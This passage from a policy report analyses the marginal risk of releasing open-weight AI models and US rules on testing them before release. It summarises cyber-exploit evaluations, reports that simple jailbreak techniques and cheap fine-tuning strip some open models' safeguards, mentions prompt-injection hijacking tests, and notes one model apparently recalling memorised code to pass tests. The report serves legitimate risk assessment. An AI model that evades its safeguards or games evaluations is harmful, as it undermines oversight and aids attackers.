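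In practice, officials may have more influence than this suggests. In June 2026 the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, and argues that the voluntary programme is really a system of compulsory approval. Both models were closed, so the companies could restrict access and restore it later. With an open model, this kind of pressure would have to succeed before publication, and the government might not know a release was coming.

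BIS comes closest to being able to forbid the release, because it can require a licence before certain technology leaves the country. But it is far from clear that BIS could use this power against a company that plans to give its weights to everyone, because its rules generally exclude published material and a ban on publishing would raise free-speech questions. Congress could pass a new law, but the law would have to survive the same constitutional challenge.

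The Energy Department could instead help the company with computing time or research money, and OMB could encourage agencies to set aside funds for open models. Order 14409 directed OMB to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Those grants might suit a developer whose open model finds such vulnerabilities. But official enthusiasm does not guarantee funding. Converge Digest pointed out that the order launching the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, did not identify a budget. Such support also usually takes more than a month to arrange, so it is more likely to affect the company's next model than this one.

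## What the evidence says about the added risk of open weights

Officials have few ways to stop an American developer from publishing weights, and it is unclear whether doing so would prevent much harm. That depends on marginal risk, the central measure in NTIA's 2024 study. NTIA had little evidence for assessing it. Much more is available now, nearly all of it about hacking.

### Marginal risk and total risk

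Total risk is all the harm people would do with a model once its weights were public. Marginal risk leaves out the harm they would have done anyway by other means. In a hypothetical case, criminals use a new open model in 100 successful attacks a year, but would have carried out 90 of them anyway with other models. The total risk is 100 attacks and the marginal risk is 10. If the same release also let defenders stop 15 attacks they otherwise could not have, it would make people slightly safer.

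Nobody can observe marginal risk directly, because it compares the world after a release with the world as it would have been without it. It also changes over time. A model that would add a great deal of risk if released in April may add almost none in September if another company has published an equally capable one by then.

### The argument for restricting a release

The case for keeping a model's weights private rests on five premises:

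1. The model gives serious help to people who want to cause harm.
2. Users can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. The same help is not available elsewhere.
5. A restriction would in fact reduce access to that help.

A restriction prevents much harm only if all five are true. The evidence for the first three is now strong, at least for hacking. Whether the last two are true depends on which other models exist when the developer wants to publish.

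### How much open models can help an attacker

The most informative tests have a model attack software or a network without human help. One of them, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It must then write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to make V8 do something it should not. The benchmark has 16 markers of success, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the percentage of available markers the model reaches.

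CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this test to an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released in June. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, about half the score of the best closed models on general sale. CAISI also gave it security puzzles drawn from a set of 285, in which the solver must break a program to find a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent, compared with an estimated 32 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 70.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release, but was well behind the strongest closed American models.

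Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It did not run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20.

The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty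 for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could defeat a well-run security team.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, which was much closer to the American models. Anthropic published its own tests the next month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. They wrote that the first model able to do this was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale largely because of this ability. They were worried most by the model's ability to turn flaws into working components and then combine them into a full attack.

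Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but the competitor's own figures support the same conclusion. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source |
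|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in eWeek |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Closed, limited access | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in eWeek |

Small differences in this table mean little because the testers used different set-ups. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, compared with 21.4 per cent in the table. But the rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far too large to be explained by differences in testing.

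The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular also found reason to distrust some of the headline scores, because GLM-5.3 often recalled the original code from its training when it had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. This recall played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined.

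This matters for CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, on which Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and slightly less for the best American models. Some of GLM-5.3's score may reflect memorization, but Irregular has seen this in closed models too, so it is not a reason to think that GLM-5.3 is further behind than the scores suggest. ExploitBench is probably less vulnerable to memorization because it provides the flaw at the start.

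There is much less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not test whether the answers were correct, so the result does not establish that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for hacking but unsettled for biology.

### Safeguards and the impossibility of recall

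The Chinese models' safeguards did little to stop them from attempting the tasks in these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests from CAISI, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Kimi K3 also attempted attacks despite its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

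These figures understate the problem because the testers changed only their prompts, while someone who holds the weights can alter the model itself. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing, which a criminal group could easily afford.

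A developer can also limit what a model knows, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is harder to reverse than a trained refusal, but GLM-5.3 suggests that further training could still add dangerous abilities. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every improvement through further training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit building. Z.ai wrote that this ability grew faster than it had expected, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. Other well-funded organisations could also train a published model beyond its abilities at release, and an assessment of marginal risk should allow for that.

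Few dispute the third premise, that nobody can undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as a basic feature of open weights, as NTIA did. Irreversibility gives developers a reason to wait when they are unsure about a model. Z.ai appears to accept some of this reasoning. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected partners, and an AI governance researcher in Beijing told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds.

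### Whether the same help is available elsewhere

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability. For each open model, it found the earlier closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI based the estimate on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience, with five attempts per model at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. In the second, a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was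 nearly seven months older. AISI gave the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it within a few months. The two House committees concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. That slightly overstates the change in the average lag, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. But the lag can be shorter for a particular skill, and on exploit building GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model announced only four months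 before it.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can.

Open models can add risk even when closed models are at least as capable. The tests compare models' abilities, not what a criminal can actually get. CAISI and AISI tested the closed American models with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure their full abilities. Paying customers get versions that screen requests, and the developer can ban customers who misuse them. Open models offer their abilities without this oversight, and much of the marginal risk of open weights comes from this difference.

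Attacks show that criminals value open models, but not how much the models add to what criminals could already do. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House committees present the break-ins as an early warning, and they do show that someone used an open model for serious crime. But estimating the marginal risk requires knowing whether the attacker could have done the same with another model or with ordinary hacking tools.

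Premise 4 was therefore largely true of GLM-5.3 when Z.ai published it. No earlier open model could build exploits nearly as well, and the closed models that could had safeguards. The premise is much less true of the next open model with the same abilities.

### What open weights add on the other side

The best data on benefits concern cost, though low prices also help attackers. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The gap was far wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the model on their own hardware might pay more or less. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition among hosting providers pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

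Other benefits, such as keeping sensitive records in-house, are harder to quantify. An open model also stays the same until its user changes it, whereas the provider of a closed model can alter or withdraw it even if customers depend on it. AISI, which takes the risks of open models seriously, uses open weights for some of its safety research because that work requires access to a model's internal workings.

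Open weights also benefit defenders. The security company Semgrep tested how well models could spot places where an application fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the open-weight model's score as 39 per cent, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 and 28 per cent. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 per cent, so the tools around a model may matter more to a defender than the choice of model.

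Z.ai has also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. However, defenders do not always need open weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview without publishing its weights, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An open model is also available to defenders the company would not pick, including small firms and volunteers who maintain free software. Neither count measures how many of the flaws have been fixed.

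The benefits of a new open model, like its risks, should be judged against the open models already available. If an attacker could use another open model instead, so could most researchers and small businesses, so a new release adds less for them too. When similar Chinese weights are already public, an American release can still add mainly a model that users have more reason to trust. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, as summarised by the Manhattan Institute, found them far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards or to hijack with instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as an email. GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's hijacking tests. No publicly known attack succeeded against it, although it gave way sooner than closed American models when CAISI developed new attacks. American models have a real security advantage, but it may be shrinking.

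### When comparable Chinese weights are already public

Premise 5 is the weakest part of the argument for restriction because an American rule on publishing weights would not bind Chinese developers. At least seven of them release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI.

If the government stopped an American company from publishing a model that scores 40 per cent on ExploitBench, an attacker could still download GLM-5.3, which scores higher. The restriction would deprive American businesses and researchers of a domestic option while barely hindering the attacker. Amazon's Ergo is probably in roughly this position, since it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks in Amazon's own results. But coding tests are an imperfect guide to hacking ability, and published cyber test results would make Ergo's marginal risk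 clearer.

Even if a new model scores the same as an existing Chinese one, releasing it could add risk if it runs on a laptop while the Chinese model needs a data centre, or if it is much easier to train further. The comparison should cover which models attackers can afford and use, as well as the highest score any open model has achieved.

Releasing an American model's weights adds more risk if the model is well ahead of the open models already available. By Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. In a six-hour test of attack development, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3. If Anthropic published Mythos 5's weights, attackers would gain capabilities that no other open model offers, so keeping the weights private reduces access to those capabilities.

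If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading ones, withholding a leading model's weights delays attackers by about that long. That delay achieves very little unless defenders use it to fix flaws. Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a delay put to use, because defenders found 10,000 flaws before everyone had a comparable tool in GLM-5.3.

Some commentators believe that nobody can now confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. An article in Lawfare took this to be the view of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and agreed with it. In June GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos in some tests of finding flaws, which Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, described as exactly what American export controls were meant to prevent. The commentators are right about abilities that open models already have,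 but their conclusion does not follow for abilities that only closed models have. In June those included most of what had made Mythos Preview alarming. GLM-5.2 could find flaws, but it was far worse at exploiting them. Aspen Digital reported that the security company XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have counted as another Mythos only if it had come out six months sooner.

Hedlin makes a different substitution argument. If the United States gave up on open models, people around the world would use Chinese ones, which might be more dangerous. American developers are also well placed to find ways to remove harmful abilities before release, and could share them. This is a good argument against banning all American open models, but a much weaker one for publishing a model far ahead of every other open model, since there would be no open Chinese equivalent yet.

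### How total risk changes the verdict

Someone who weighs marginal risk would publish the imagined 40 per cent model, because withholding it would prevent hardly any attacks. Someone who weighs total risk would judge the model much more harshly, because it can help people break into computers, its safeguards will not last, and criminals will use it. On this view, the existence of GLM-5.3 does not justify publishing it.

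Marginal risk is the better measure for deciding on a single release because it counts only the harm that the decision can affect. Total risk is more useful for deciding how much to spend on defence. A bank, for example, has to protect itself against every model that criminals can use, regardless of which developer published first.

Judging one release after another by its marginal risk can mislead officials. Scores for the leading open models on ExploitBench rose from between 21 and 24 per cent in June to 32 per cent in July and 54 per cent in August. Kimi K3 added fairly little compared with the best open model before it, but it raised the baseline for judging the next release. Within about two months of GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai announced an open model nearly as good at building exploits as one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell. If developers in both countries reason this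 way, each can point to the other's latest model and call its own release harmless, while the total risk keeps growing.

The remedy is to apply the test to policies instead of single releases. Officials could compare a future in which American developers publish whatever they like with one in which they withhold any model well ahead of the best open one. The second policy would not affect a model like Ergo, but it would delay the release of a model like Mythos 5 until open models had nearly caught up. The length of the delay would depend on Chinese developers. If they kept publishing at their present pace, each delay would last a few months. If more of them delayed releases as Z.ai did, the American delays would last longer, and an American release that went ahead anyway would add more risk than one does today.

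## Testing models before release

To hold back only the open models well ahead of the rest, a government would have to know how capable a model was before its developer published it. No federal rule today guarantees that the US government will know this. From 2023 until January 2025, developers had to report on their largest training runs. Since June 2026, the government has instead invited some developers to submit unreleased models for testing, and several members of Congress want to go further.

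### Reporting, testing and licensing

Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell the government certain facts, such as how it trained a model and how the model performed in safety tests, but may publish the model whatever it reports. In voluntary testing, officials examine the model itself if the developer agrees, and the developer may ignore the results. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. Some rules fall in between, such as those that require tests but give no one the power to block a release.

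Deadlines matter more for open models than for closed ones, because a report that arrives on the day a developer publishes weights is too late to affect the release.

### The reporting duty of 2023

In Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

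A company had to report:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them
- who owned and held the weights, and how it kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model

The security questions assumed that the developer meant to keep its weights private. The reports could still have helped with open models, because officials would have heard about a large training run well before the developer released the weights.

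However, the duty might have missed many open models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, so its main training run would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations, some 20 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Later stages of training add to the total, but a model like Ergo could plausibly stay below the threshold. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger, as GLM-5.3's gains from further training showed.

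In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers covered by the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A president could try to revive the duty. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information needed to carry out the Act, and BIS has long used it to survey industries that matter to defence. Advanced AI now matters to defence too. But those surveys mostly examined supply and production, whereas Biden's order required continuing reports on the safety of a product sold mainly to civilians. No court ruled on whether the Act authorised that requirement. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have also had to interpret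 such laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

A narrow duty to report large training runs and their military relevance would probably have the best chance in court. Section 705 is temporary, so a new duty under it would depend on Congress keeping the section in force. Section 705 is also a power to gather information, which makes it a poor basis for forbidding publication.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

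Trump's order of June 2026 uses measured ability instead of computing power. A stronger draft nearly took effect in May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony after it had invited AI executives. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before wider access, and the final order allows 30.

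Section 3 of the White House order sets out a process with four steps:

1. **Build a test.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
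2. **Designate the model.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. **Give the government access.** The developer may let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its secrets and intellectual property.
4. **Choose trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

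The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, not before public release. The process therefore suits a staged launch, in which the government gets access first, then the partners, then everyone. A developer that planned to publish its weights straight away would have to add a partner stage or agree on a different starting point for the 30 days.

The order is also meant to put this early access to use. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate fixes. These provisions could help defenders use the time a delayed release gives them.

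Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers their "publication" and "distribution" as well as their development and release, so it applies to open weights. It does not stop officials from using a licensing power that another law gives them, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Lennett's reading that the clause explicitly forbids a licensing scheme is therefore slightly too strong. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so an open developer could cite section 3(c) in an argument with officials but could not sue under it.

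### How voluntary the tests are

The government began testing unreleased models before the order. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June suggests that refusing a government request can be difficult. The company had planned to make the model available to everyone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the restricted launch was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration later cleared a broad launch, according to reports on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this made government approval a regular part of releasing a frontier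 model.

One case does not establish a general practice, but companies have other reasons to cooperate. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists credibility and access to trusted customers among the possible benefits. Officials can also use other powers, as they did earlier in June when the government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, told reporters that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

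### What is known about the August framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Reuters on 3 August that the tests were final but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also kept the framework private, although it is not classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

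Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the most detailed account of the White House meeting on 4 August, draws on several people briefed on the meeting. A covered model must be closed, be state-of-the-art, and pose a national security risk. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

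The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. That offers some reassurance to people already using open models, but does not by itself settle what officials might ask of a developer before release.

Order 14409 does not distinguish open from closed models, and the NSA's threshold is based only on cyber ability, so the exemption for open models comes from the framework. The administration could therefore end the exemption without a new executive order. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering doing so, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. WIRED reported about a week later that the White House was preparing the change.

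Several important details are still unknown:

- Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition, a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.
- Even companies that work with open weights do not know whether they may submit a model voluntarily, or what would follow if they did.
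- It is unclear who the trusted partners are, and whether foreign governments can be among them.
- The review involves officials from several agencies, so a developer may not know whose opinion counts most.

This secrecy has critics on the left and the right. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but no good reason to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public records request for the framework. Chilson's distinction is sensible, because developers could train for the test questions if they were published, while the definitions would only show companies how the programme applies to them.

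### Whether open models should be exempt

The review would cost small developers proportionately more than large ones. OpenAI or Google can afford to keep a finished model in a secure facility for a month while restricting their own employees' access, but a start-up that depends on a single release may find this much harder.

The reported exemption also reflects the lower capability of open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that they did not yet match the best American closed models. But lower capability is a better argument for a high threshold than for an exemption. Models below the threshold do not count as covered frontier models anyway, so the exemption affects only open models that pass it. Most small developers are unlikely to have such a model, which also weakens the argument from cost.

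The administration also wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that it hoped they would be adopted worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Testing only American models could delay them while the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released theirs without waiting. A thirty-day delay is substantial when open models trail closed ones by only a few months.

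Even so, the exemption may not help American developers as much as the White House hopes, since customers may prefer models with government approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in Biden's White House, warned that the treatment of open models could benefit Chinese developers (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). He has a point if the policy makes all open models look equally untested. But ending the exemption would not bring Chinese developers into the framework. The policy adviser Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

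The main argument against the exemption for open models is that a test can affect a model's release only if it is done first. If officials find a serious danger before publication, the developer can postpone the release, give defenders a head start or keep the weights private. The exemption therefore removes testing where it is most useful.

A 30-day review would still have limits. Removing dangerous material from the training data of a nearly finished model would mean retraining much of the model. Officials would also have to test what the model could do after someone had altered it, the standard in Biden's 2023 order. That takes more time and skill than testing a closed model as customers would use it.

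On balance, a threshold based on ability should apply to both open and closed models. It would exempt most open models and cover the few whose release might add substantial risk. The government could address the objection about cost by providing secure computing for small developers and starting its tests earlier in training.

### What Congress might require

Congress could replace this arrangement with a binding one. Three major proposals pending in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

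The **FRONTIER Act** is the furthest developed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July. It began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Its requirements vary with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The largest developers would also need independent organisations to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines these as risks of a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

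According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers deployment decisions and the security of model weights, and undergo an annual audit. All frontier developers would also have to publish information about a new model "before or when" they deploy it. For an open model, publishing at deployment is too late, because the public would get the information and the weights at the same time.

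The July bill would also give the government a stronger power, to suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article in a Foundation for American Innovation newsletter. This power could stop an open release if officials acted in time. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer.

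Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The requirement would presumably cover publishing weights, since that is a form of release. Of the three approaches, it would be the surest way to prevent weights from being published, but also the most exposed to a free-speech challenge.

The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies so that officials could learn about a model while the developer could still change its training. It would also let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability could be especially hard on open developers, who cannot supervise copies of their models. The burden would depend largely on whether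 developers remained liable after someone else had altered the weights. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, overlooks open weights. It would require companies to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model could shut down its own service, but not the copies on other people's machines.

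None of these proposals is likely to affect a release soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

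The states have moved faster than Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should have to publish their safety plans.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning, and does not exempt open-weight models. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law protects whistleblowers and generally requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

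New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

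These laws can make a company think harder before releasing a model, and a company that breaks its own published safety plan may face penalties. But none of the duties described here requires a company to get a state's permission before release. California's threshold may also miss efficient models. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, but if Ergo took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Amazon would not have to publish the report on it that California requires for each new frontier model.

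The Trump administration has tried to prevent state rules of this kind. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. It also told officials to make some federal funding depend on states' AI laws, and to prepare a proposal for Congress. In March 2026 the White House released recommendations for a single national standard, which WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises.

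An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That requires a court ruling, or a valid federal regulation or act of Congress that overrides the law (pre-emption). The December order can still influence states through the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. Its effect on state laws on frontier AI looks limited so far, since Illinois passed SB 315 after Trump signed the order and New York is registering developers.

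Pre-emption would spare open developers from having to follow several states' rules, which would especially help small companies. But because the federal framework reportedly exempts American open models, state laws contain the main binding safety duties specific to releasing them. If a court or Congress removed those laws without replacing them, a developer could publish a highly capable open model without any such duty, state or federal.

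Congress has gradually retreated from broad pre-emption. The Great American AI Act could have overridden all three states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful overall. The narrower FRONTIER Act of July would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

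| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach open-weight developers? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting duty | Revoked | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No |
| Order 14409 and the August framework | In force, voluntary | Reportedly exempts American open models | No, except through informal pressure |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Probably, with duties that depend on size | Yes, if officials act before publication |
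| MONITOR Act | Pending | Probably, for advanced models | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably | Yes, though most measures start after 18 months |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, if large enough | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Yes, if large enough | No |

### An American developer about to publish

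Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a strong model in January 2027 (case 1). Under the framework as reported, the company does not have to tell the federal government and may not be able to join the voluntary review. It can ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for a separate test, but neither side has to agree to one. If the company is large and its model meets the states' definitions, the company must have a published safety framework and, in California, issue a report by the day of release, but no state official has to approve the framework, the report or the release.

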